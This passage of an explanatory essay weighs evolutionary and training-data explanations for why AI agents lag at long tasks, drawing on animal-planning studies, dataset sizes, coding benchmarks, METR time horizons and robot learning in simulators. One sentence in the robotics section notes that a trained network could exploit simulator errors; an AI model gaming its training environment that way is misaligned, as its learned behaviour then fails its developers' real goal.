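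Erdil illustrates this ability with two examples from early 2025 in which models failed. Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, because the internet is full of guides to the game, but when it played, it was stuck in that cave for two or three days. In a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who studies the limits of language models, a model could open any of ten files for $1 each, and one of them contained a password worth $3. Finding the password costs $5.50 on average, so the sensible choice is not to start. Models usually opened files anyway and lost money.

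Because the puzzle takes only a few steps, Erdil treated poor judgment about what to do as a separate weakness from losing track of a long task, and thought that AI had both. The evolutionary argument applies much better to poor judgment. Nearly everyone can see that a $3 prize isn't worth $5.50, but people differ enormously at running a large organisation for years. By the variance test, everyday good sense therefore looks like walking, while months-long professional work looks like chess. Erdil's essay similarly describes senior management as a very new skill that people are particularly bad at, and puts substantial parts of it among the work that AI should take over relatively early.

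Richard Ngo argued in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that staying coherent over time is very difficult, and that people still struggle with it even though evolution presumably optimised them hard for it. This fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation. Moravec took people's clumsiness at abstract thought as a sign that it evolved recently. If people are also clumsy at sticking to a plan for months, evolution may not have optimised them for that either. Or staying coherent may simply be difficult for any system, in which case it doesn't matter how long ago the ability evolved.

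In an April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, another former Epoch AI researcher, Patel used Moravec's reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that people differ from other animals in their ability to make long-term plans and carry them out. This would make long-term planning a recent skill, so AI should acquire it soon. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from.

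Patel objected that although stalking a gazelle is complicated, evolution gave lions that goal, and a lion dropped in the Sahara wouldn't work out that it should hunt lizards. Erdil replied that the genome has too little room for detailed instructions and that a person with no relevant experience would do only slightly better than the lion.

### How far ahead do animals plan?

Behaviour can bring benefits months later without involving a plan. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (2013) gives long-distance migration as an example, since inborn rules for responding to the surroundings can be enough. In the paper, planning means pursuing a self-set goal for longer than the animal's current motivation, such as hunger, would last. According to the paper, this ability should be limited to some animals, because it needs a larger brain, which uses a lot of energy, and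 most animals probably manage without planning. The paper reports that wild male orangutans plan their direction of travel, and communicate it to others, one day ahead.

Experiments on birds have tested similar time spans. Researchers let western scrub-jays learn which places would have no food the next morning, then gave them food to hide. The birds hid more of it in those places. Canada jays didn't do this, according to the review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024).

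A harder test is whether an animal can provide for a need it doesn't feel yet. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can. Results from scrub-jays, Eurasian jays and squirrel monkeys appear to contradict it, but rats and rhesus macaques failed the same kind of test. The review also reports that critics see no evidence of human-like foresight in these experiments, and that some of the results have failed to replicate.

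In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tested whether crows can choose a tool in advance. They showed the crows an apparatus containing food, let them choose one of five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They concluded that crows can plan for specific future events, but acknowledged that two decades of research have produced no consensus on whether any animal can.

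Ravens seem to save tools for later use and tokens for later bartering. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) reports this result and notes that other researchers interpret it differently. Such behavior is hard to interpret because a bird that has learned that an object brings food may keep it without thinking about the future. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (2023) describes a continuing debate over how far nonhuman planning extends, how flexible it is and which mechanisms produce it.

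People do worse on these tests than one might expect. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, gave four-year-olds, five-year-olds and young adults a version of a problem that wild chimpanzees had faced. They needed two tools to get a reward. The adults got it, and more five-year-olds than four-year-olds did, but both children and adults struggled to pick the two correct tools before using either. Adults can plan a career and still have trouble with this, so an animal's failure on a single test is weak evidence that it can't plan.

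Even if every positive result holds up, the longest span of planning they show is about a day. The pattern across species also suggests that planning is fairly young. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor around 300 million years ago. If planning went back that far, Canada jays, rats and macaques should have inherited it, unless their ancestors lost it. It seems more likely that some crows and jays evolved it separately from apes, long after both groups could see and move well. This reading is tentative because researchers have tested few species and the failures may be due to the tests. But if planning did evolve more than once, in such different brains, it may also be a fairly small addition to a brain that already sees, moves and remembers.

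Hunting, fleeing and giving up on a hopeless chase are ancient behaviors that last minutes or hours. The evolutionary explanation is therefore strongest for tasks of that length, which agents still do unreliably. It is much weaker for work lasting weeks.

### Long human plans depend on recent inventions

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec gave a reason to think that people's longest plans aren't a product of evolution. Human minds evolved to hold the skills and memories of a stone-age life. People have kept up with the growing complexity of the last ten thousand years through inventions such as the division of labour, schooling and written records, so more and more essential human activity takes place outside our bodies and minds.

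A programmer who spends a month on a software release works this way. The plan is in a list of open issues and a calendar, and colleagues ask about anything that is late. Patel admitted to being easily distracted and struggling to keep a long-term plan in mind, and guessed that the models of early 2025 were only slightly worse at it. If so, the part of agency that spans months is at most a few thousand years old and consists largely of text, which language models handle well. The evolutionary explanation would then predict that AI acquires it early.

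A person using a calendar still has to look at it, notice that the plan is failing and care about it, and those abilities could have evolved long ago. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company SSI, recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions.

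Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, which in machine learning estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. On Sutskever's account, people's emotions evolved mostly in earlier mammals, and a person without them may not be a workable agent.

The case of a man who could solve puzzles but not run his life closely resembles AI that passes exams but fails at long projects, and it may be the best evidence for an evolutionary explanation of agency. But it is a single case recalled in conversation, and it doesn't show that the missing ingredient is hard to build, since a skill can be old and essential without being complicated. Sutskever thinks emotions are relatively simple, perhaps simple enough to map out fully, and that their simplicity is why they still work in a world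 so different from the one they evolved in.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Narayanan objects that researchers repeat Moravec's paradox as a fact although nobody has tested it. Testing it would require rating how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then checking whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. The result would depend on which tasks were in the sample.

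Many tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them routinely. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or identifying hit songs. Researchers mostly ignore these two groups. They work on tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, because they know a solution exists, and on tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI, because those make useful products.

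Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Across all 100, difficulty for people has no relation to difficulty for AI. Leaving out the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both creates a perfect inverse relation among the rest. Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox describes what AI researchers find worthwhile to work on and can't predict which problems will be easy for AI.

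A defender can answer part of this. Nobody can reliably predict stock prices, so a theory about which human skills are well tuned doesn't apply to them. Measuring brightness requires almost no algorithm, so evolution could have had little advantage there. Erdil needs only the claim that AI will take longer to match people at heavily tuned skills, which is narrower than the slogan that hard things are easy and easy things are hard.

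That narrower claim still lacks a test, which would require estimating in advance how old and how valuable various skills are, then comparing that ranking with the order in which AI matched people. One case in Erdil's essay doesn't fit the claim. In the 2010s, AI matched people at outlining the objects in a photograph, before it could hold a fluent conversation, even though vision is far older than language. According to Narayanan, computer vision used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox, but people stopped discussing it as one after performance rose sharply in 2012 and 2013. The main scientific ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s, and it came when researchers used graphics chips to run them.

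A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that outlining objects is a small part of seeing. In late 2026, errors in visual perception still caused most of the wrong answers on Google's exam of questions that people find easy. But the reply also shows how flexible the theory is, because whenever AI masters part of an old skill, a defender can say that evolution really tuned the part that remains.

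The age of agency is especially hard to determine because it is unclear what counts as one skill. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate ability that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. The same could be true of shipping a software release. The task is a few decades old, but it draws on memory and persistence, which are far older, so anyone ranking skills by age has to specify which date to use.

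### People also learn new skills quickly

In the interview with Sutskever, Patel also asked why AI models need so much more data to learn than people do. Sutskever answered that evolution may have given people a large head start in vision, hearing and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they have had good eyesight for years, and Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving.

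Mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people's advantage came only from inherited preparation, they should learn these subjects as laboriously as models do. But people learn them from a tiny fraction of the data and seem to have a deeper grasp of what they know. Sutskever concluded that people may simply have better machine learning. The argument is about how people learn, not how well they perform, since models were already better than the average person at both subjects.

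Sutskever illustrated the difference with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks that AI models are even more extreme versions of the first student, and that this is why their skill at programming contests carries over poorly to other work.

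Evolution may have made humans better general learners by tuning the brain's learning algorithm, which would fit Erdil's second premise. But this would undermine the ranking of skills by evolutionary age, because better general learning would help people with algebra as much as with running errands. By itself, it can't explain why AI mastered algebra first.

The amount of training data could explain why agency lags behind mathematics and coding. Models may learn everything less efficiently than people do, but make up for it in mathematics and coding by training on more examples than anyone could read in a lifetime. People's advantage would then show only where examples are scarce. Erdil's fifth premise already allows for this explanation, and with it the argument no longer depends on agency having evolved long ago.

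Sutskever's inference is open to doubt. Someone learning to code relies on attention and on a sense of when an attempt is going badly, and evolution may have given people both. Sutskever also acknowledged that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case some of people's advantage would come from processing power. If agents are just inefficient learners, though, enough examples of long tasks should improve them quickly, as the data explanation predicts.

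## Do capabilities arrive in the order of their training data?

Patel's version of the data explanation is that the order in which AI gains capabilities has "everything to do with how much relevant training data exists". Whether that is true depends on what counts as a capability and which data are relevant to it, and Patel didn't specify either.

To test whether capabilities arrive in the order of their training data, researchers could define a capability as success at a stated rate on a stated set of tasks. Its relevant data would be recorded examples of someone doing tasks of that kind, in a form a model can learn from, and researchers would have to count them before testing the model. If the explanation is right, then of two tasks that are equally hard for an expert, models should first master the one with more recorded examples. A skill that arrives late despite plentiful records, or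 early with hardly any, would count against the explanation.

Writing may be a skill that lags despite plentiful training data. Patel asked why language models are such mediocre writers when they have been trained on all the good writing. One answer is that no automatic check can grade an essay the way tests grade code. If that is right, the lack of such a check is holding the skill back, not the amount of data.

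A weaker version is that more examples help if everything else is equal. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Erdil's evolutionary argument includes it. The data explanation can account for the lag in agents on its own only if the stronger version is true and records of people carrying out long tasks are much scarcer than text and code.

### How much of each kind of record exists

Text is plentiful. FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, has about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The Stack v2, a public collection of source code, has about 900 billion. The size of a mathematics collection depends heavily on what it includes. OpenWebMath has about 15 billion tokens, while the later MegaMath has 371 billion, partly because it adds mathematical code and synthetic text.

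Recordings of people using computers come in several forms. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes 55,603 screen videos collected from the internet, mostly tutorials. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses AgentNet, a set of step-by-step human demonstrations of tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. *CUA-Suite* (2026) provides continuous video of experts working in 87 professional applications. The largest collection belongs to a company, Standard Intelligence, and *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes training on part of it.

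| Material | Size | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | 15 trillion tokens | FineWeb |
| Public code | 900 billion tokens | The Stack v2 |
| Mathematics | 15 to 371 billion tokens | OpenWebMath, MegaMath |
| Screen recordings held by one company | 11 million hours | Standard Intelligence |
| Screen videos from the internet | 10,000 hours | *VideoAgentTrek* |
| Computer tasks with every step recorded | 22,625 tasks | *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* |
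| Expert work in professional software | 10,000 tasks, 55 hours | *CUA-Suite* |
| Complete records of projects lasting days or weeks | No large public collection known | – |

Screen recordings are plentiful. Standard Intelligence can compress almost two hours of video into a million tokens, so its 11 million hours would come to roughly 5.5 trillion tokens, more than a third the size of FineWeb. But a video doesn't record which key someone pressed or where they clicked, so developers train a second model to infer the action between two consecutive screens. *VideoAgentTrek* reports extracting 1.52 million steps from 39,000 tutorials this way, about 39 steps per video.

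Recordings with reliable labels are few and short. The expert demonstrations in *CUA-Suite* average about 20 seconds per task. According to *Watch and Learn* (2025), collecting such demonstrations is very expensive and slow. Its method instead extracts actions from web videos. Showing these actions to general-purpose models as examples raised their scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, by up to three percentage points.

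None of this comes close to a record of a month's work. At Standard Intelligence's compression rate, 160 hours of screen video would take at least 80 million tokens and would still leave out anything the person decided in a meeting or in their head.

### Why the web keeps the product and loses the work

People mostly publish what will be useful to someone else. If a programmer fixes the login fault from the first section, GitHub will show the new code, a short note about the change and perhaps some discussion. It probably won't show the hour the programmer spent suspecting the wrong file, or the fix that broke the nightly backup. Many programmers combine a day's attempts into one change before publishing. Mathematicians do the same when they publish a proof without the approaches that failed.

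Projects that fail altogether often leave no public record. The plans, messages and calendars used to coordinate a successful project usually belong to an employer, who has good reasons to keep them private. Tutorials are a poor substitute because the presenter already knows the answer and can edit out mistakes.

This affects what a model can learn from pretraining, because predicting the next token of a finished document differs from choosing the next action. At step t, an agent has to estimate

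P(aₜ | g, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

which is how likely each next action aₜ would be if a competent person were pursuing the goal g, given every observation o and action a so far. Those earlier actions include the agent's own mistakes. In a finished program or proof the earlier parts are nearly always right, so it contains few examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it.

The web contains fragments of this. In forum threads and bug reports, people describe a problem, try suggestions that don't work and eventually find one that does. These records usually cover a single problem and rarely show how someone kept a large project on course.

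A defender of the evolutionary explanation can accept all of this. The remaining disagreement is about how much recorded work would make up for the head start evolution gave people.

### Does performance follow frequency?

Most of the classic studies of this question predate 2025. The largest looked at images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as particular animals or activities, appeared in five collections of captioned pictures. They then tested 34 models that recognise or generate images. Performance on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

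performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of examples and b is the gain from having ten times as many, so steady gains need exponentially more data. If a model recognises a bird 40% of the time after 1,000 pictures and 50% after 10,000, it would need a million to reach 70%.

Udandarao and colleagues found that a concept's frequency still predicted performance in a model trained after the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures were removed from a collection of 200 million. They were checking whether the relationship might arise because common concepts have more training pictures that resemble the test pictures. It also appeared with entirely artificial data. But recognising a bird takes one step, so the result can't be applied directly to a task with hundreds of steps.

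Language models also do better on familiar material. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that they would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same complexity, and worse when the correct answer was unlikely text. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), it got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding is equally mechanical.

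Training for reasoning reduced this effect but didn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show*, repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It made acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, though using second letters is much rarer. But when all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. The advantage of common tasks was easiest to see on harder problems, so it may also affect long tasks, which are hard.

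At a given model size, reasoning has improved much faster than factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to extremely obscure ones. Across 100 models with public weights, newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. The estimated improvement was 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In reasoning, by contrast, a small model from 2026 can match one ten times larger from 2023.

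Li's explanation is that a model has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a student contest began, whereas better training can compress a procedure. If that is right, the data explanation should fit facts best and fit skills like planning less well, since those are mostly procedure.

Most of these studies only observe a correlation. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled what the models saw in pre-training. They trained small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems told as stories, with settings such as a zoo or a school. One setting appeared in problems of every length up to 20 operations, and a second only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. They varied how common the second setting was, then gave each model the same RL on both settings.

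When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. At 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations. So exposure was the cause, but its effect looked more like a threshold than a steady increase. A small number of simple examples in pretraining was enough for RL to build on.

These were tiny models doing arithmetic, not agents. But if long tasks work the same way, the fragments of real work on the web may already give models enough to start from, and what they lack would be practice after pretraining.

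### One problem, many programming languages

Programming languages come close to a natural experiment. Researchers can give a model the same problem in languages with vastly different amounts of training data, and the reasoning required stays roughly the same.

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) did this with four models and nine languages, including Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages so new that the models had probably seen almost nothing of them. The scores below are averages for the four models on the hardest of three problem sets, with one attempt per problem.

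| Language | Public GitHub projects, July 2025 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 71% |
| R | 981,000 | 56% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 63% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 49% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 55% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 36% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.5% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% |

Ranking the languages by number of projects gives nearly the same order as ranking them by score, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. From Racket to Python, the score rises by about 13 or 14 points for every tenfold increase in projects, much as the image studies would suggest. The score collapses for languages with fewer projects than Racket. Most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, meaning that the code broke the language's basic rules and failed regardless of its logic.

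Giagnorio and colleagues also measured the effect of adding data by continuing the pretraining of two models on about 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit. The Stack v2, by comparison, has 900 billion tokens. Scores on the hard problems rose from around 1% or less to about 15%. They rose above 25% when the researchers also restored the models' ability to follow instructions, by adding the difference in weights between the ordinary and instruction-following versions. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because the training changed while the language stayed the same. It also suggests that a model with a lot of related experience needs relatively few examples to learn something new.

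The models in that study, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, were already old when it came out, but newer models also struggled with deliberately awkward programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in languages such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but the top score in any of the five esoteric languages was 11.2%. Showing the models three solved examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

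This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data as well, because Brainfuck would be difficult even with a million projects to learn from. Scores within the esoteric group also don't closely track the amount of data. By GitHub's topic labels, Whitespace had 125 projects and Befunge-98 had 86, yet every model scored zero in Whitespace and the best result was in Befunge-98. Sharma and Chopra think scarce data is the main cause, but acknowledge that proving it would require an invented language, so that researchers could control how much of it models saw in training.

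A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) got very different results on the same problems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, they ran six models as agents that could edit files, run their programs without limit and submit up to three answers. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Both solved every problem in Whitespace.

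The strongest agents had found a way around their lack of experience. Instead of writing Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that produced Brainfuck, and corrected those. GPT-5.4's results on the 80 Brainfuck problems were as follows:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Read the language's documentation and write one answer | 2 |
| Revise the answer up to five times after seeing it run | 5 |
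| Work as an agent, but write all the Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent and generate Brainfuck from Python | 79 |

The model was the same throughout, so differences in training data can't explain why it solved 79 problems instead of two. The last step still fits the data explanation, because the model was drawing on its extensive experience with Python. Replacing Python with JavaScript or Rust made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, so the gain came from using a familiar language rather than Python in particular. The rise from five to 29 is harder to explain this way, because the agent was still writing Brainfuck directly and repeated trial and error made up for some of the missing data.

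All six models scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary programming, but they ranged from 11.3% to 99.7% on the esoteric languages. When Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written advice on the successful strategy, its total stayed at 12 solved Brainfuck problems, but a small library of helper code raised it to 64. Sonnet evidently had trouble building and debugging what the strategy required, even when it knew the strategy. Long tasks demand a similar skill, and counting examples of a programming language in the training data doesn't measure it.

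### Time horizons in different kinds of work

If the data explanation holds beyond programming, agents should manage longer tasks in fields with more records. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) allows a rough comparison by estimating models' 50% time horizons on nine existing benchmarks.

Science questions, mathematics contests and programming had similar horizons, about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, or 1 to 2.5 minutes for every 100 minutes in the first group. Computer use was improving about as fast as the others but was roughly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

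Capabilities have broadly arrived in order of how much training data they had. Text, code and mathematics have enormous public collections and long horizons, while computer use had few demonstrations and short horizons. The match is poor within the first group. The mathematics collections are between a sixtieth and two fifths the size of The Stack v2, a code collection, yet the horizon on mock papers for AIME, an American mathematics contest, doubled about every three months. The ease of checking contest answers may matter more than the number of recorded solutions.

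Driving fits the training-data explanation worst. Tesla can collect recordings from its customers' cars, so driving data can hardly be scarcer than data on clicking through a spreadsheet. The evolutionary explanation fits driving better, because driving depends on seeing and reacting quickly. It can also account for some of the trouble with computer use. OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But WebArena, a test of web browsing, gives models the structure of each page as text, and horizons were short there too, so poor visual perception can't be the whole reason.

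METR warns that its estimates are noisy. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OSWorld's task lengths came from the duration of demonstrations, adjusted for the share of tasks that people failed. Video question answering had no meaningful horizon, because questions about longer videos were hardly any harder. METR's data also included very few fields with short horizons. On its current time-horizon page, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and the inventory gives no way to predict most of those differences.

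### Can the data explanation be wrong?

Each mismatch so far between training data and capability can be explained after the fact. Models do better in Lua than in R, although Lua has about half as many projects, and Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that this is because Lua resembles Python. GPT-5.4 may have handled Brainfuck because it had seen so much Python, and driving may lag because few recordings show emergencies. Any of these explanations may be true, but if "relevant data" can mean whatever made the model succeed, the data explanation fits every possible outcome and can't be used to predict any of them.

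*A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on object-oriented programming, a common way of organising larger programs. It reports that models sometimes score no better in widely used languages than in less used ones. One model scored 2.35% in PHP, which the study classes as less used, and 2.05% in Java, though the gap is too small to mean much. The paper suggests that the diversity and quality of training data may matter more than how widely people use a language. That is plausible, but unless researchers measure data quality beforehand, the same explanation could be given for almost any result.

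The difficulty is easier to see in symbols. Suppose that the effective amount of data for a task T is

D(T) = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

where each n is the size of one source, such as Python code or forum threads, and each w is how much an average token from that source helps with T. Anyone can count the n's. But if a defender chooses the w's after seeing which skills arrived first, almost any order will fit.

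Researchers could instead measure the weights in advance by training small models with and without each source and recording how much each source improved performance on T. They could then use the weights to predict which skills larger models will master first. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers can control training data this way, at least on a small scale. But the weights may change. Experience with Python barely helped the model with Brainfuck until it could run its programs and build a generator, so weights measured without tools would have given the wrong prediction for agents.

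Outsiders also can't count the sources used to train the leading models, because companies don't publish their training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) offers a partial solution. How often two terms, such as France and Paris, appear together in the training data strongly predicts how simply the model represents the relation between them. A predictor based on this pattern also worked on a second model with different training data. Researchers could therefore estimate what a model was trained on without relying on its performance, which would avoid the circularity. So far the method covers simple facts, and it requires access to the model's internals.

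A fair test for long tasks would train one copy of a model on complete records of several thousand week-long projects, including the dead ends and corrections, and another copy on an equal number of tokens of finished work from similar projects. Before testing them, the researchers would have to state how much longer they expected the first copy's time horizon to be. If the two time horizons were the same, the missing record of how people work would not be the reason that agents lag.

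## Why did robots learn to walk before they learned to use their hands?

Robotics offers a test of the two explanations, because walking and handling objects are both ancient skills. Locomotion is far older than the grasping hands of primates, which have been evolving for tens of millions of years. If difficulty depended on age alone, engineers should have found walking harder than handling objects. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg described the opposite in *Marketing's Paradox*, a late 2025 newsletter article from the robotics trade association A3, calling robots' mobility "really, really good" and their dexterity "still really far behind". Walking on two legs is much younger than grasping, at several million years, but four-legged robots also walked well long before robot hands could do much.

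Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), recalls that Heinrich Ernst, a student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks by 1961. Waseda University in Tokyo began work on two-legged walking machines a few years later. Factories have used robot arms for sixty years, but mostly to repeat the same movements on the same parts. The ability to handle whatever objects are put in front of them still lags.

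### How a legged robot learns in a simulator

A simulator is a program that calculates how a body moves when motors turn its joints and its feet press on the ground. Sim-to-real transfer means using on a physical robot a behaviour that it learned in such a program. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Their method works as follows:

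1. The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once, on ground that includes flat areas, slopes, rough patches, obstacles and stairs.
2. Each copy receives a random command to move in some direction at some speed.
3. Fifty times per simulated second, a neural network reads the copy's speed, tilt and joint positions, plus 108 measurements of the ground around it, and chooses a target position for each joint.
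4. The program scores the resulting movement.
5. After a short stretch of movement, the training algorithm adjusts the network towards the actions that scored well, and all the copies carry on with the new version.
6. After 1,500 adjustments, the researchers load the network onto the real robot.

The score is a weighted sum of nine terms:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉r₉

Each r measures one aspect of the movement, and each w sets how much that aspect counts. The main terms reward the robot for moving at the commanded speed and penalise it for moving in other directions. Others penalise motor effort, jerky joint movements and collisions, and one rewards longer strides, partly because they look better. The network has to learn a gait during training because none of the terms describes one.

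The copies start on easy ground. A copy that walks off the edge of its patch moves to a harder patch next time, and one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves to an easier patch. The height of the stair steps increases from 5 to 20 centimetres.

A network trained this way could learn to exploit errors in the simulator. Rudin and colleagues therefore gave each copy a different amount of friction with the ground, added sensor noise at levels measured on the real robot, and shoved every copy once every ten seconds. Developers often also vary the robot's mass and control delays. A network that copes with thousands of slightly different robots will probably cope with the real one, even though nobody knows its exact properties.

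ANYmal's rigid parts follow well-known physics, but its joints contain springs, and several layers of software delay each command. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) found these effects nearly impossible to write as equations, so they recorded the real motors, trained a second network to predict the turning force that each command produces, and built that network into the simulator.

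### From eleven hours to fifteen minutes

Learning a complex skill by trial and error on a physical robot typically takes weeks or months and can damage the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues built a simulator that ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and each of their training runs took at most 11 hours on one personal computer.

The real ANYmal then ran 25% faster than its previous record. It followed commands more accurately and used less energy than it had with the best hand-designed controller. When it ran forward, its average speed was within 2.2% of the commanded speed. It also learned to get up after a fall, which Hwangbo and colleagues believed no four-legged robot of similar complexity had done before.

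Two years later, Rudin and colleagues cut training to under four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for uneven ground, using one graphics chip. The amount of simulated experience is easy to work out:

experience = time steps per adjustment × 0.02 seconds × 1,500 adjustments

They compared three main settings, from 49,152 to 196,608 time steps per adjustment, counted across all the copies. That comes to between 17 and 68 days of simulated walking.

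The same approach soon produced harder movements. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), the robot learned without expert demonstrations to cross randomly arranged obstacles and climb onto a platform 0.9 metres high, choosing among its skills as it went. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking controllers for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in a quarter of an hour on a single graphics card. The training included rough ground, shoves and randomised physics.

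Pulkit Agrawal, a roboticist at MIT, has argued that simulation can make up for millions of years of evolution. *Moravec's paradox*, an essay on robot learning, recounts his argument but mostly doubts that simulation will be enough for general-purpose robots. Agrawal seems to be right about walking, which robots learned with very little practice by evolutionary standards. But engineers supplied much that evolution had to develop from scratch, including a working body, a definition of good walking and a series of progressively harder exercises.

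Even a humanoid that walks well can be unsafe to stand near. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid, because it balances by putting large amounts of energy into its legs, which can hit someone hard if it falls. The half-sized humanoids in popular videos are a poor guide to this danger, since doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by eight and the energy by at least as much.

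### Why simulators help hands less

Goldberg (2025) explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Fingers touch an object at several places that change from moment to moment. The object and the fingertips bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic features of both surfaces. These details are very hard to measure, so a simulated grasp can look right but be physically wrong.

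Small errors also matter more when a robot uses its hands than when it walks. If a walking robot's foot lands a millimetre from where it should, the next step can correct the error. Goldberg gives the example of a robot handling a glass of water, where an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop the glass.

Soft objects add to the difficulty. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, a colleague at the robotics company Robust.AI, who notes that a wooden block can lie on any of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. A simulator has to calculate how the cloth folds, and a controller has to handle whatever shape results.

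Rewards are also harder to design for hands than for walking. Rudin and colleagues used the same nine reward terms for every kind of ground, because walking well depends mainly on the robot's own movement. Success at a hand task depends on what happens to the object, so a program that scores turning a sock has to determine whether the sock is inside out, and that test can't be reused for turning a key in a lock. The program also has to give sensible credit for partial progress, which is difficult when a half-turned sock can look worse than an untouched one.

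Hands can still learn in simulation. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block and later to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and Rudin and colleagues list how long that took:

| Skill | Training time |
|---|---|
| Learned walking on difficult ground, before 2021 | 12 to 120 hours |
| ANYmal on uneven ground (Rudin and colleagues, 2021) | About 20 minutes |
| Two humanoids (Seo and colleagues, 2025) | 15 minutes |
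| OpenAI's hand turning a block | Up to 14 days |
| OpenAI's hand with a Rubik's cube | Several months |

The projects used different computers and training methods, so the times aren't a precise measure of difficulty. But they suggest that a hand needs far more practice than legs do, even in simulation.

### How big is the data gap?

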